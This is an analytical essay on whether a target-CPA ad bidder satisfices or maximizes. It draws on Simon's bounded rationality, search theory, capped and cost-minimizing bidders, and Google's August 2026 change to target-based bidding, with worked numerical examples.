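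A pure threshold chooser won't necessarily buy modestly, since its rule also permits the largest acceptable purchase. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, has argued that a satisficer may even have reason to become a maximizer.

The closest match for the bidder in this literature is a two-stage procedure from Manzini, Mariotti and Tyson (2013), as described by Artinger and colleagues. A decision maker first keeps the satisfactory options and then, if several remain, maximizes among them. The bidder can follow this procedure exactly by keeping the policies with an average cost of $10 or less and then taking the one with the most conversions. The first stage is satisficing, but the result is the same as constrained maximization.

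Simon also considered choices with several pay-offs that have no common measure, such as a job's salary, climate and prestige. He gave each component i its own aspiration level kᵢ and counted an outcome as satisfactory only if the pay-off Vᵢ was at least kᵢ for every i. The bidder has such levels for average cost and total spending, but not for conversions. In a 1964 paper, Simon argued that the whole set of requirements on an action can count as its goal. But the bidder is also instructed to maximize conversions, and that instruction doesn't set a level to reach.

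### Finding the optimum of a simplified world

In his Nobel lecture, Simon gave "satisficing" a wider meaning. Management science has to produce advice that a firm can compute from the data it has, and he described two ways to do this. One is to simplify the problem until its optimum is computable. The other is to keep more of the real detail and look for a good-enough answer. He first called only the second approach satisficing, but then extended the word to the first, writing that people can also satisfice "by finding optimum solutions for a simplified world".

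His example was a planning problem he had worked on with Holt, Modigliani and Muth. A company facing uncertain, fluctuating demand can keep production and employment steady by paying to hold extra stock. Finding the best balance of costs was too hard to compute in general, so the researchers assumed that all the cost functions were quadratic. The best decision rule is then linear and needs only the expected level of future sales, not the whole range of possibilities. This rule is optimal for the assumed costs but, at best, satisfactory for the real company.

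A target-CPA bidder satisfices in this sense. The standard model of its task assumes known prices and fixed rival bids, and its formula needs only the expected number of conversions from each click. The formula is optimal in that model, but in real auctions rivals change their bids and predictions are wrong, so the advertiser's result is at best close to optimal.

The target plays no part in this, however. Maximize conversions without a target would still solve a simplified version of the auctions, as would a profit maximizer that relies on predicted sales. A target-CPA bidder with perfect forecasts and unlimited computing power would no longer satisfice in the simplified-world sense, although the $10 target would bind exactly as before. Because the label describes a gap between a model and the world, it applies to nearly every practical optimizer, including one with no limit on spending.

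In its most general use, Artinger and colleagues note, satisficing means the opposite of optimization, so any model that doesn't rely on optimization techniques counts. They couldn't find this meaning in Simon's early papers and date it to his later work. A bidder that solves a linear program isn't a satisficer in this sense, even though its answer is only approximate.

### Optimizing one metric and satisficing the rest

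Machine-learning engineers use "satisficing" in their own sense, which spread through the teaching of the computer scientist Andrew Ng. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) has a chapter on "optimizing and satisficing metrics", and DeepLearning.AI's course *Structuring Machine Learning Projects* includes a lecture on the same terms.

KDnuggets' *How to Improve Machine Learning Performance?* (2017) explains that a team that cares about n measures of a system should optimize one and treat the other n − 1 as satisficing, meaning that each only has to meet a threshold. In its example, the team wants the most accurate classifier that runs in under 10 seconds and uses less than 10 megabytes of memory.

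Suppose two classifiers both meet the memory limit. One runs in 2 seconds with 92% accuracy, and the other takes 9 seconds with 93%. The rule selects the slower one because it is more accurate, and the 7-second difference doesn't affect the choice when both run in under 10 seconds.

The target-CPA bidder makes the same kind of choice when it picks 400 conversions at $10 over 100 conversions at $4. Conversions are the optimizing metric, and average cost and total spending are the satisficing metrics. This usage fits the bidder exactly, but "satisficing" here describes how the system treats a metric. Calling average cost a satisficing metric therefore doesn't imply that the bidder as a whole is a satisficer.

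*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to large language models. Its method, SITAlign, guides a model's answers while the model is generating them, without retraining it. The method maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold. In outline, it chooses a policy π, a set of probabilities for the next piece of text, to

maximize E[Q₁] − β₁D, subject to E[Qᵢ] ≥ βᵢ for each secondary goal i.

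Q₁ is the predicted helpfulness of the finished answer, and each Qᵢ is a predicted score on another goal. D measures how far π departs from the original model, and β₁ sets the penalty for departing. Apart from that penalty, the problem has the same form as the bidder's. Each threshold applies to an expected score, much as the target applies to an average cost. Each threshold also has a multiplier that measures how strongly it affects the objective. The multiplier is zero when the expected score is above the threshold, just as λ is zero when the target is slack.

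To support the use of a threshold, the researchers generated 20 answers to each test prompt and scored them with a model trained to rate harmlessness. Scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so the researchers suggested −12 as a level that is good enough. In their main tests, SITAlign beat the leading method that combines several goals by 22.3% on helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 rated its answers as better or equal, while keeping to the harmlessness threshold. A gain of this kind makes sense because extra harmlessness doesn't count once the threshold is met, so the method can give it up for helpfulness, as the bidder gives up a low average cost for more conversions.

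The 2025 paper *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* credits Simon's 1956 article with the idea that people optimize their main goals and keep other goals above acceptable thresholds. Simon's 1955 paper instead gives every component of the pay-off a threshold and maximizes none of them. The 2025 paper also illustrates satisficing with someone who prefers a good-enough solution found quickly to an exhaustive search for the best. That is the search rule, which SITAlign doesn't use. Calling constrained maximization "satisficing" makes it sound closer to Simon's original proposal than it is.

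### Is satisficing just optimizing with search costs?

Satisficing may seem to be a form of maximizing that accounts for the cost of looking for options. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* explains satisficing partly in these terms, as the use of rules of thumb to save on the cost of collecting information and the effort of thinking.

The economist George Stigler developed the theory of search along these lines in 1961, using the example of someone buying a used car. The buyer should keep looking until the cost of one more search equals its expected gain.

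The house sale shows how this produces a threshold. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and each new offer costs the seller $200 in delay and advertising. If she has an offer of $18,000, the next one has a one-in-five chance of beating it, by $1,000 on average. The expected gain is $200, the same as the cost of waiting, so she should take the first offer of $18,000 or more. An observer would see her set a level, search, and stop at the first offer that meets it, though she is maximizing her expected proceeds after costs.

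Simon had already derived a similar result in the appendix to his 1955 paper. If the seller must sell by a certain day, her best acceptance price on any earlier day is the price she can expect if she waits. With one free offer a day from the same range, she expects $15,000 on the last day, when she must accept any offer. Her acceptance price is therefore $15,000 the day before and $16,250 the day before that. The threshold falls entirely because she is maximizing her expected price, even though it looks like an aspiration level that adjusts to disappointment.

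Statisticians found another case, the secretary problem, in which the optimal strategy is itself a satisficing strategy. An employer sees candidates in random order, can't go back to an earlier one, and wants to maximize the chance of hiring the best one. The solution, which Artinger and colleagues cite from Gilbert and Mosteller (1966), is to let about the first 37% go and then hire the first candidate who is better than all of those.

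Simon complained that Stigler had "poured the search theory back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". He objected that to calculate the best acceptance price, a seller needs to know how likely every offer is on every remaining day. A seller who doesn't know this can still start high, watch the offers that come in and adjust. Simon allowed that, in the long run, adaptive aspiration levels might lead to the same choices as an optimum that includes search costs. He cared more that people can follow the adaptive procedure, while they usually can't perform the calculation.

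Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who has developed Simon's approach, also rejects the reduction to optimization. With Artinger and Jacobs, he defines satisficing as a search for an option that meets an aspiration level "but does not optimize". The three accept that optimization is the standard when someone knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities. When the possible outcomes are unknown, or the problem is too large to solve, nobody can identify the optimum. Simple rules should then be judged against complex ones by their results, which are sometimes better.

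It is hard to decide between the two views by experiment. In the study by Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) that the survey describes, people examined options one by one and stopped when they found one above their aspiration level, but Stigler's searcher would also stop at a threshold. The equivalence is mathematically sound where its assumptions hold, but it can't show that a person who stops at a threshold has calculated that threshold. Simon and Gigerenzer have the better argument on that point.

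The target-CPA bidder's status doesn't depend on who wins that dispute, because its target limits outcomes, not search. The $10 target restricts the average cost of what the bidder buys, but the bidder can consider any number of auctions and compute for any length of time. Stigler's house seller would hold out for almost $20,000 if further offers cost nothing and never ran out, so her willingness to settle for $18,000 depends on the cost of search. In the standard autobidding model, the bidder still stops after block D even though it knows every price and probability before the first auction and has nothing left to search for.

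The bidder also doesn't stop after a good find. After it buys a conversion for $4, it enters the next auction. It declines block E because the price is too high for its remaining allowance, even though it has identified those conversions.

Real bidders do search in another way, since they have to estimate the right multiplier from incomplete data. Engineers might stop improving the estimate once the results were good enough, which would be satisficing in Simon's original sense. But they could do the same for a bidder with only a budget, or for one that maximizes profit.

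| Sense of "satisficing" | Does the target-CPA bidder fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search until one option meets the aspiration level, then stop | No | It keeps buying after it finds acceptable clicks, and looks for the highest acceptable multiplier |
| Accept any policy whose average cost is within the target | On cost only | Block A alone would do, but the bidder takes the acceptable policy with the most conversions |
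| Set a threshold for every component of the pay-off and maximize none | No | It has thresholds for average cost and spending, but none for conversions |
| Keep the satisfactory options, then maximize among them | Yes | This is constrained maximization in two steps |
| Find the optimum of a simplified world | Yes, with or without a target | It relies on predictions and a simplified model of the auctions, as most practical optimizers do |
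| Use any method that doesn't rely on optimization | No | It solves, or approximates, a constrained optimization problem |
| Optimize one metric and hold the others to thresholds | Yes | Conversions are the optimizing metric; average cost and spending are the satisficing metrics |
| Stop searching when another search would cost more than it is expected to gain | No | The target limits the cost of what it buys, not the amount of search |

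## A limit on cost compared with a ceiling on conversions

The $10 target limits the average cost per conversion, but it doesn't set a ceiling, a number of conversions beyond which more are worth nothing to the bidder. A bidder with a ceiling can meet the same cost limit as a target-CPA bidder and buy far fewer conversions. The two also respond differently, sometimes in opposite directions, when prices, supply or the target change.

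### A bidder that needs only 150 conversions

Suppose a driving school can take on only 150 new pupils this season. Its bidder counts the first 150 sign-ups and gives no credit for any after that. The average cost may not exceed $10, and when two purchases score equally, the bidder picks the cheaper one. The task is then:

make min(N, 150) as large as possible, subject to S ≤ 10 × N, and among the purchases that tie for first place, choose the one with the smallest S.

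The expression min(N, 150) is the smaller of N and 150, so the score rises with each conversion up to 150 and then stays flat.

In the five-block campaign, this capped bidder buys block A and half of block B, getting 150 conversions for $800, an average of $5.33. Under the same cost limit, the target-CPA bidder gets 400 conversions for $4,000, an average of $10, which is exactly the limit. The capped bidder could pay another $700 for its 150 conversions and still meet the limit.

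A free conversion raises the target-CPA bidder's spending but lowers the capped bidder's. The target-CPA bidder gains $10 of allowance, which lets it buy another 0.7 of a conversion from block E for about $17. The capped bidder uses the free conversion in place of one from block B and spends $8 less.

The capped bidder's low spending depends on the tie rule as well as the ceiling. Without the tie rule, every purchase of 150 or more conversions within the cost limit has the same score, so the bidder might spend either $800 or $4,000.

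| | No tie rule | Cheaper purchase wins ties |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Ceiling of 150 conversions | Anything from $800 to $4,000 | $800 |

A ceiling on the goal therefore doesn't limit activity by itself, because doing more after reaching the ceiling brings neither gain nor loss. The tie rule doesn't affect the target-CPA bidder, because only one purchase yields 400 conversions within the cost limit.

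Even with both features, the capped bidder will pay a lot for a conversion that counts. Suppose it has bought 149 conversions for $792 and the next one costs $700. Buying it would bring the total to $1,492, an average of just under $10 per conversion, so the bidder buys it. The tie rule selects the cheaper option only when scores are equal, and 150 conversions score higher than 149.

The ceiling can also be slack. With a $5 target, neither bidder can reach 150 conversions, so both buy block A and a third of block B, getting 133 conversions for $667. They behave the same at every target up to $5.33 and differently above it.

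So far the ceiling applies to the expected number of conversions, as the objective does in the standard model. If it applied to actual sign-ups, the bidder would have to allow for chance, because clicks that bring 150 sign-ups on average fall short about half the time. If each click converts independently with a probability of 5%, the bidder needs about 176 expected conversions for a 98% chance of at least 150 sign-ups. That costs $1,008 instead of $800. A school that wanted more certainty would have to buy more clicks, unless its bidder could wait for the sign-ups to arrive and stop at the 150th.

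### Three changes

Both bidders try to get the highest score they can, so their purchases change with their circumstances. The table shows the result of each of three separate changes to the original campaign: a fall in the price of block A, a doubling of supply at every price, and a higher target. Neither bidder has a budget.

| Change | Target-CPA bidder | Capped bidder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 conversions for $4,000 | 150 for $800 |
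| Block A falls from $4 to $1 | 421 for $4,214 | 150 for $500 |
| Every block doubles in size | 800 for $8,000 | 150 for $600 |
| Target rises from $10 to $11 | 431 for $4,738 | 150 for $800 |

When block A becomes cheaper, both bidders save $300 on it. The capped bidder keeps the saving. The target-CPA bidder puts it towards block E, where $300 of allowance permits about 21 more conversions. These cost $514, so its total spending rises by $214.

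When every block doubles, the target-CPA bidder doubles its purchases and its spending. Its bid can stay the same, since it now wins twice as many clicks at the same average cost. The capped bidder can get all 150 conversions from the larger block A, at $4 each, so it no longer needs block B.

Raising the target to $11 gives the target-CPA bidder another $400 of allowance. Each conversion from block E now uses only $13 of that allowance, so the bidder gets about 31 more conversions. The capped bidder already had unused allowance at $10, so raising the target doesn't change how many conversions it gets.

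An advertiser could run the third test on a real account. If volume rises with the target, the bidder had not reached a ceiling. If volume stays the same, the cause could be a ceiling, a binding budget, or a lack of further conversions to buy. Even in the standard model, a bidder with a $10 target and a $2,400 budget buys no more conversions when its target rises to $11. The advertiser would have to raise the budget as well to tell these cases apart.

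### Why a ratio sets no scale

The target-CPA bidder doubles its purchases in the doubled market because its limit is a ratio. If buying N conversions for S dollars meets the condition S ≤ T × N, then buying kN conversions for kS dollars meets it too, for any positive k, because k cancels from both sides of kS ≤ T × kN. If 400 conversions for $4,000 are acceptable, so are 4,000 for $40,000 and 4 million for $40 million.

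By contrast, a budget of S ≤ $4,000 sets a scale, because a purchase that uses all of it breaks the limit as soon as k exceeds 1. A ceiling on conversions also sets a scale, by making the extra conversions worthless. The table shows what each limit does as the market grows. The capped bidder again breaks ties in favour of the cheaper purchase.

| Size of every block | $10 target CPA, no budget | $2,400 budget, no target | Ceiling of 150 conversions, $10 limit |
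|---|---|---|---|
| 100 conversions | 400 for $4,000 | 300 for $2,400 | 150 for $800 |
| 200 conversions | 800 for $8,000 | 400 for $2,400 | 150 for $600 |
| 1,000 conversions | 4,000 for $40,000 | 600 for $2,400 | 150 for $600 |

The budget fixes total spending, the ceiling fixes the number of conversions, and the target fixes only the average cost per conversion. In the original campaign, the target-CPA bidder stops at 400 conversions because the price of the next one keeps rising. If the auctions had an endless supply of conversions at $8, a bidder with a $10 target and no budget would have no best purchase, because it could always do better by buying more.

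Google similarly describes campaigns with unconstrained budgets as scaling in line with the stated target. It says daily spending may fluctuate as the software takes up "additional profitable scale" from increased demand and improvements to the system. It also advises advertisers to leave a buffer in the budget, so that the target, rather than the budget, limits spending. On whether spending can grow indefinitely at a given return, Google says that advertisers can raise daily budgets but the software may not spend them in full. In the five-block campaign, the bidder leaves $6,000 unspent after block D because of the size of the market, and it would leave less unspent in a larger one.

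Most real campaigns have a budget, and Google promises to always respect daily and monthly budget limits. For a target-CPA bidder with a $10,000 budget, the budget therefore sets the scale of the campaign. If every block grew to 500 conversions, the target alone would allow $20,000 of spending, but the budget would stop the bidder after 1,333 conversions, at an average cost of $7.50 each.

The driving school could try setting a budget instead of a ceiling. If the task is read as two inequalities, an ordinary target-CPA bidder with $800 to spend should buy exactly the 150 conversions the school needs. But the right budget depends on prices, and the number of pupils a fixed budget brings in changes with the market. In the doubled market, $800 buys 200 sign-ups from block A, 50 more than the school has places for. If the price of block A rises to $7, $800 buys only about 112.

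### A Google strategy that aims at a share of impressions

Google does offer a bidding strategy that targets a level of the thing the advertiser wants. Target impression share sets bids so that an ad appears in a chosen percentage of the auctions where it could appear. Google's launch announcement, *Use Target Impression Share to increase brand awareness* (2018), described the strategy as a way to meet "a specific impression threshold".

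The advertiser chooses a percentage and a position: anywhere among the search results, among the top ads, or first among the top ads. Google's *About Target impression share bidding* gives the example of an advertiser who asks for 65% in the first position, and the software sets bids to help the ad appear there 65% of the times it could. If 10,000 searches qualify, the target is 6,500 appearances. Suppose rivals then leave the market and the old bids would win 8,000. The software now has a reason to lower its bids, whereas a bidder that maximized impressions under a cost limit would take all 8,000 and use the savings to look for more.

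The strategy also reverses the roles that cost and quantity have under target CPA. An advertiser can set a maximum bid per click, which Google's developer page *TargetImpressionShare* lists as a bid ceiling next to the target fraction. Google warns that a maximum set too low can keep the strategy from reaching its goal. If half of the 10,000 searches require a bid above $2 and the advertiser's maximum is $2, the ad can't appear on more than 50% of them. The target here is a level of impressions, and the price limit restricts the bids that can be used to reach it, whereas under target CPA the target is itself the price limit.

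A 65% target limits the bidder relative to the number of searches, but not in absolute terms. If searches double to 20,000, the bidder needs 13,000 appearances to meet the target, and spending will probably rise too. A 100% target, which Google suggests for searches on the advertiser's own brand name, leaves no ceiling because it covers every available impression.

Google's description also leaves open whether 65% is a ceiling, beyond which further appearances count for nothing, or a set point, which a controller steers towards from both sides. Either way, Google doesn't instruct the software to get as many impressions as it can, whereas under target CPA it does instruct the software to get as many conversions as it can.

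### Are goals and constraints interchangeable?

All of this assumes that we can distinguish the bidder's goal from its constraints, which looks easy in a textbook problem. Eilon (1971), in *Goals and Constraints*, observed that when a manager has one function to optimize and a list of preset constraints, the goal "appears to be clear". If there is also an algorithm for solving the problem, anyone who follows it should reach the same result.

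Simon had already questioned whether the distinction means much. His 1964 paper *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* considers the diet problem, a standard linear programming exercise in which a planner knows the price and nutritional content of various foods and looks for the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional requirements. One could say that the goal is to save money and nutrition is a constraint, or that the goal is a nutritious diet and the planner has to be economical. Simon counted the whole set of requirements as the goal, so he regarded the choice between these descriptions as largely arbitrary.

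Applied to the bidder, this is a serious objection. Suppose another bidder receives the reverse of the target-CPA bidder's instruction:

make S as small as possible, subject to N ≥ 400.

It also buys blocks A to D, for $4,000, since those are the 400 cheapest conversions. Here the number of conversions is fixed and the bidder minimizes cost. If the two instructions describe the same problem, then calling $10 a limit while denying that 400 conversions counts as enough is only a choice of words, and the contrast with the capped bidder disappears.

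Mathematics makes the objection stronger. Economists use the term duality for pairs of problems like this one, in which the objective of each becomes the constraint of the other. The link runs through the shadow price. The target-CPA bidder buys a click with conversion probability q and price p whenever p ≤ q × (T + 1/λ). Write μ for T + 1/λ, the most it will pay per expected conversion. The rule is then to buy whenever

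μq − p ≥ 0.

The cost minimizer follows the same rule. It assigns a credit of μ dollars to each expected conversion and buys a click if the credit covers the price. If it gets fewer than 400 conversions, it raises μ and tries again. Any μ above $16 and below $24 yields exactly 400, and the same range works for the target-CPA bidder. The two could therefore place identical bids in every auction of the campaign, and an observer could not tell from the bids alone which instruction each was following.

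Chen (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising*, works out the minimizing version for a bidder that owes an advertiser at least G impressions. Chen first combines the cost and the requirement in a single expression, a Lagrangian, in which each impression won adds its price and subtracts μ. The expression is smallest if the bidder wins every impression cheaper than μ and no others. Chen then finds the μ at which the bidder wins G impressions. In a second-price auction, that μ is the best bid. The requirement allows more than G impressions, but the solution buys only G because additional impressions cost money.

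### Different responses to the same market

The equivalence holds for one market at a time. Neither advertiser specifies μ, so the software has to find it, using a different test for each instruction. The target-CPA bidder adjusts μ until its average cost reaches $10, and the cost minimizer adjusts it until it has 400 conversions. A third bidder, with a $4,000 budget and no target, adjusts μ until it has spent the money. In the original campaign, all three tests happen to lead to the same purchases, blocks A to D.

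| Market | $10 target CPA | At least 400 conversions at the lowest cost | $4,000 budget, no target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 for $4,000 | 400 for $4,000 | 400 for $4,000 |
| Every block doubles in size | 800 for $8,000 | 400 for $2,400 | 533 for $4,000 |
| Block A falls to $1 | 421 for $4,214 | 400 for $3,700 | 412 for $4,000 |
| Block A rises to $7 | 350 for $3,500 | 400 for $4,300 | 381 for $4,000 |

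When supply doubles, the cost minimizer gets all its conversions from blocks A and B at an average cost of $6. It can cut its bid to just above $8, while the target-CPA bidder keeps bidding up to $24. If supply stays at its original level and block A's price rises to $7, the cost minimizer still buys its 400 conversions, and its average cost rises to $10.75. The target-CPA bidder drops to 350 conversions, as it did under the $7 reserve price.

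The cost minimizer can match the target-CPA bidder in every market in the table if its minimum number of conversions is reset for each one. In the doubled market, the minimum would have to be 800. But finding that number requires working out how many conversions a $10 average allows, which is the problem the target-CPA bidder solves. The instruction to get as many conversions as the target allows needs no such change between markets. Since advertisers choose their settings before the auctions take place, the two instructions are not interchangeable for them.

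Simon's argument does apply to an agent that only has requirements. If a bidder had to get at least 250 conversions, for at most $3,000, at an average of no more than $10, and did not rank the purchases that met these requirements, there would be no good reason to call any one of the three its goal. His paper also allowed that requirements are more goal-like when they motivate the decision maker or guide the search for actions than when they only test a proposed action. This distinction is of limited help with the bidder, because μ combines conversions and cost in a single score and both guide every bid.

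In a later paper, Simon separated goals from constraints more sharply. He defined behaviour as substantively rational when it suits the achievement of given goals within the limits of given conditions and constraints, and said that only the goals depend on the actor. He was describing how economists think about rationality, which he contrasted with the study of how people actually reach decisions, so he wasn't withdrawing his 1964 argument. The definition also fits the bidder imperfectly, because auction prices are a given condition but the advertiser chooses the $10 target as much as the goal of getting conversions.

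The comparison with the capped bidder depends only on whether the instruction includes a number of conversions, not on which quantity we call the "goal". The capped bidder's and the cost minimizer's instructions include one, and the target-CPA bidder's doesn't.

A business can have a point at which it has enough sign-ups, even if its bidding software has no such limit. In Simon's theory of organizations, as TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of* summarizes it, each goal is an end for the activities below it and a means to the goals above it. Sign-ups are the bidder's end, but the driving school needs them only as a means of filling 150 places and may be content once those are full. If the school sets only a $10 target, the bidder will keep buying sign-ups until it has 400.

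### Contracts for a fixed number of impressions

Publishers have long sold advertising in quantities fixed in advance. Under a guaranteed-delivery contract, an advertiser pays an agreed price for an agreed number of impressions, such as 10 million shown to men in California during one month. In *SHALE* (2012), which presents an algorithm for such contracts, the publisher must deliver at least the promised number of impressions, all to the audience specified in the contract.

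Some platforms fill these contracts through an internal auction, according to Chen, so that they can use cheaper opportunities instead of serving the ads at a fixed high price. The software then faces the cost minimizer's problem, and it corrects its bid at intervals, much as a bidder with only a budget does. If the contract requires G impressions from T eligible auctions, and N of those auctions take place in an interval, the software should win N × G/T of them. Let W be the number it actually wins. The new bid is

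new bid = old bid + ε × (N × G/T − W),

where ε sets the size of the correction.

Suppose a contract calls for 10,000 impressions out of 100,000 eligible auctions. In an interval with 2,000 auctions, the software should win 200. If it is bidding $5 per thousand impressions, ε is 1 cent per thousand, and it wins 260 auctions, or 60 too many, it lowers the bid to $4.40. If it wins only 150, it raises the bid to $5.50. If the number of eligible auctions doubles to 200,000, the software needs to win one auction in twenty instead of one in ten, so it can bid less. A target-CPA bidder would keep its bid and buy twice as many impressions.

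The contract bidder is thus close to the capped bidder, which also buys a fixed quantity as cheaply as it can when that quantity is within reach. They differ when the quantity is out of reach. The capped bidder then buys only as many conversions as its $10 limit on average cost allows. Chen's formulation has no cost limit and assumes that there are enough auctions, so the bid rises as high as needed to buy the full quantity.

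The contract bidder minimizes the cost of delivering a fixed number of impressions. The fixed number doesn't make it a satisficer in Simon's original sense either, because no cost counts as good enough if a lower one is available. If it can deliver the 10,000 impressions for $40 and then finds a way to do it for $39, it switches to the cheaper way.

Buying the cheapest impressions can serve an advertiser badly. *Bidding for Representative Allocations for Display Advertising* (Ghosh, McAfee and colleagues, 2009) studies a publisher that bids for impressions on behalf of its own contracts, against outside buyers. Those buyers often know more about a user than the publisher does. For example, a shop may recognize someone who searched its site for a music player and bid more to reach them. A low price is therefore a sign that informed buyers see little value in the impression, and a publisher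 that fills a contract with the cheapest impressions fills it with the worst ones. This raises the publisher's revenue in the short term but may lose it the advertiser later.

Their solution fixes the quantity at d impressions and limits the average price to t. Target CPA imposes the same kind of ratio limit, but here the limit also caps total spending at t × d, because d is fixed. For 1 million impressions and an average price limit of $2 per thousand, the cap is $2,000, however large the market becomes.

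Within those limits, the bidder tries to make the contract's share of impressions as even as possible across prices. If 10 million impressions qualify and the contract needs 1 million, the ideal is to win 10% of them at every price. A constant bid can't do this, since it wins every impression priced below the bid and none priced above it. Ghosh and colleagues therefore have the publisher randomize. In the simplest version of their method, the publisher enters each auction with a set probability and, if it enters, draws its bid at random from a range. The bidder thus has a required number of impressions and a limit on their average price, and its objective is to spread the impressions evenly across prices rather than to maximize their number or minimize spending.

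A platform can still try to increase its total revenue when each contract fixes the number of impressions it must deliver. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Delivery Policy to Minimize User Traffic Consumption in Guaranteed Advertising*, designed a method that satisfies all of a platform's contracts with close to the least possible user traffic. They recommend it because the platform can use the traffic it saves to accept more contracts and earn more revenue.

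## Is the target a limit or a value to hit? Google's change of August 2026

In the standard model, a bidder can run out of money while its average cost is still below the target. Many of Google's budget-limited campaigns did so until 17 August 2026, when Google began to move their costs up towards the target. A campaign that used to pay $6 per conversion under a $10 target now pays closer to $10. A bidder would have no reason to pay more if the target were only an upper limit, so the change casts doubt on that interpretation.

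### What Google changed

Google illustrates the change with a campaign that has a $10 target CPA but has recently paid $5 per conversion. From 17 August, its cost per conversion rises toward $10 unless the advertiser lowers the target. Google doesn't adjust targets or budgets itself, and says the update won't directly increase spending. But if spending stays the same while the cost per conversion doubles, the campaign gets half as many conversions.

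The change covers Search, Shopping and Travel campaigns, as well as Performance Max and Demand Gen, which spread ads across several of Google's channels. Hotel and Display campaigns already worked this way, while App, Video reach and Video view campaigns keep the old behaviour. Google's *Bidding and Budgeting Updates to Scale Your Growth* said the rollout would take a few weeks. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27* that it finished on 27 August.

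Google's reason for the change is that raising the budget of a campaign that was beating its target could increase the cost per conversion by an unpredictable amount. Google now wants the target to mean the same thing whatever the budget. Ginny Marvin, its liaison to advertisers, said the target would become "the only lever for efficiency" in budget-limited campaigns (Finn, *7 Things We Learned From Ginny Marvin*).

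Advertisers who want to keep a $5 average can lower the target to $5. Those with a fixed budget can switch to Maximize conversions, which Google recommends for the "highest volume of conversions" that the budget can buy. This implies that target CPA no longer aims for the highest volume within a fixed budget. Marvin, however, advised budget-limited campaigns generally not to switch, but said that Maximize conversions still suits advertisers who can't raise their budgets.

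### Two ways to spend $1,200

Suppose the five-block campaign has a $10 target and a budget of $1,200. A constrained maximizer buys blocks A and B and gets 200 conversions at an average of $6. A bidder that spends the same money at an average of $10 gets only 120. Both purchases stay within the budget and the target, so the bidder with 120 conversions isn't maximizing conversions under the two limits.

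It isn't satisficing on cost either, because a satisficer with a $10 aspiration level would accept an average cost of $6 and have no reason to raise it to $10.

The new behaviour can still be written as a maximization problem if the limit on average cost becomes an equation:

make N as large as possible, subject to S ≤ B and S/N = T.

The answer is B/T, or 120 conversions. The equation rules out buying 200 conversions because their average cost would be below T. It also makes N equal to S/T, so maximizing conversions is the same as maximizing spend.

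Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads' Target-Based Bidding Update For Ecommerce* describes the target as changing from a ceiling into a destination, and adds that the system will pursue additional, more expensive conversions. With a fixed budget, however, these replace a larger number of cheaper ones.

### What predictability costs

The table shows what each bidder gets as the budget grows, with the target still at $10.

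| Budget | Most conversions within both limits | Average cost | Conversions at a $10 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 100 | $4 | 40 |
| $1,200 | 200 | $6 | 120 |
| $2,400 | 300 | $8 | 240 |
| $4,000 | 400 | $10 | 400 |

Google's claim about predictability holds in this example. If the advertiser doubles the budget from $1,200 to $2,400, the maximizer's average cost rises from $6 to $8, and the size of the increase depends on the price of block C. The bidder that holds its average cost at $10 exactly doubles its conversions. But it gets fewer conversions than the maximizer at every budget below $4,000.

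The new behaviour also makes a budget increase look more productive. The additional $1,200 brings 120 more conversions at an average of $10, compared with 100 for the maximizer, which has already bought the cheaper conversions. To return to 200 conversions at $10 each, an advertiser needs a budget of $2,000.

Some advertisers reported swings that the standard model doesn't predict. Aaron Levy described a campaign with a $12 target that was paying $8 per conversion and might jump to $16 if the advertiser doubled its budget, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Clarifies Smart Bidding Update After Advertiser Concerns*. A constrained maximizer's average cost per conversion would rise too, but never above $12. If Levy's description is accurate, the old system sometimes failed to enforce the target as a limit. Google could have fixed this problem by enforcing the limit, without raising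 the cost per conversion of campaigns that were below it.

### A limit can be loosened without harm

Loosening a limit never reduces what a constrained maximizer can get, because every purchase it could make before is still available. With a $1,200 budget, it gets 200 conversions whether the target is $10 or $12. A bidder that holds its average cost per conversion at the target gets 120 conversions at $10 and 100 at $12, and tightening the target to $6 raises its total to 200.

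Outbrain, another advertising platform, offers a setting that it describes as a limit. Its help page, *Max Average CPA Bidding Strategy*, says the algorithm spends as much of the budget as it can without exceeding the maximum. The page tells advertisers to use the number as an "absolute cap" and not as a way to optimize the campaign. It suggests starting 20–30% above the cost that similar ads achieve, and says a slightly higher setting does no harm because the algorithm always seeks the lowest possible CPA. That reason makes sense if the algorithm seeks the lowest CPA for the amount it spends, as a constrained maximizer does when its budget binds. It can't be quite literal, because a bidder that only minimized its average CPA would buy block A and stop.

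Some Google advertisers had used the target in the same way. Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Ending Target Overperformance* quotes Joey Bidner, a freelance campaign manager, who wrote that several of his best accounts had deliberately loose targets. The budget controlled spending, and the target was a safeguard in case costs rose sharply.

Google's suggested replacements don't fully restore that arrangement. If the advertiser in the example lowers the target to $6, the new bidder gets the same 200 conversions, but only until prices change. Suppose block A falls from $4 to $1. The old bidder, with its $10 target, would get 225 conversions for $1,200. The new one would keep its average at $6 and get 200 until the advertiser noticed and lowered the target to $5.33. If block A instead rises to $7, the old bidder would get about 162 conversions at an average of $7.38, while a bidder that can't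 exceed $6 would get none.

Maximize conversions has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't limit average cost. If every price tripled, it would spend the $1,200 on 100 conversions at $12 each, with no $10 limit to prevent it.

### How the average could end up at $10

Google has described the result of the change but not the mechanism. In *Google Is Making Smart Bidding More Obedient*, Vallaeys lists several possibilities, including higher bids, different auctions and changes in how Google spreads spending over the day. He also suggests that Google may now treat the target more like a set point, meaning a value to hit. Vallaeys runs Optmyzr, which sells software for managing Google campaigns.

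A set-point controller compares the average cost with the $10 target. It raises its bid to win costlier conversions when the average is below the target and lowers its bid when the average is above it. If conversions from every block arrive evenly through the month, a bid just below $24 produces an average of $10 and uses up the $1,200 after 30% of the month. The campaign gets 30 conversions from each of blocks A to D, or 120 in all.

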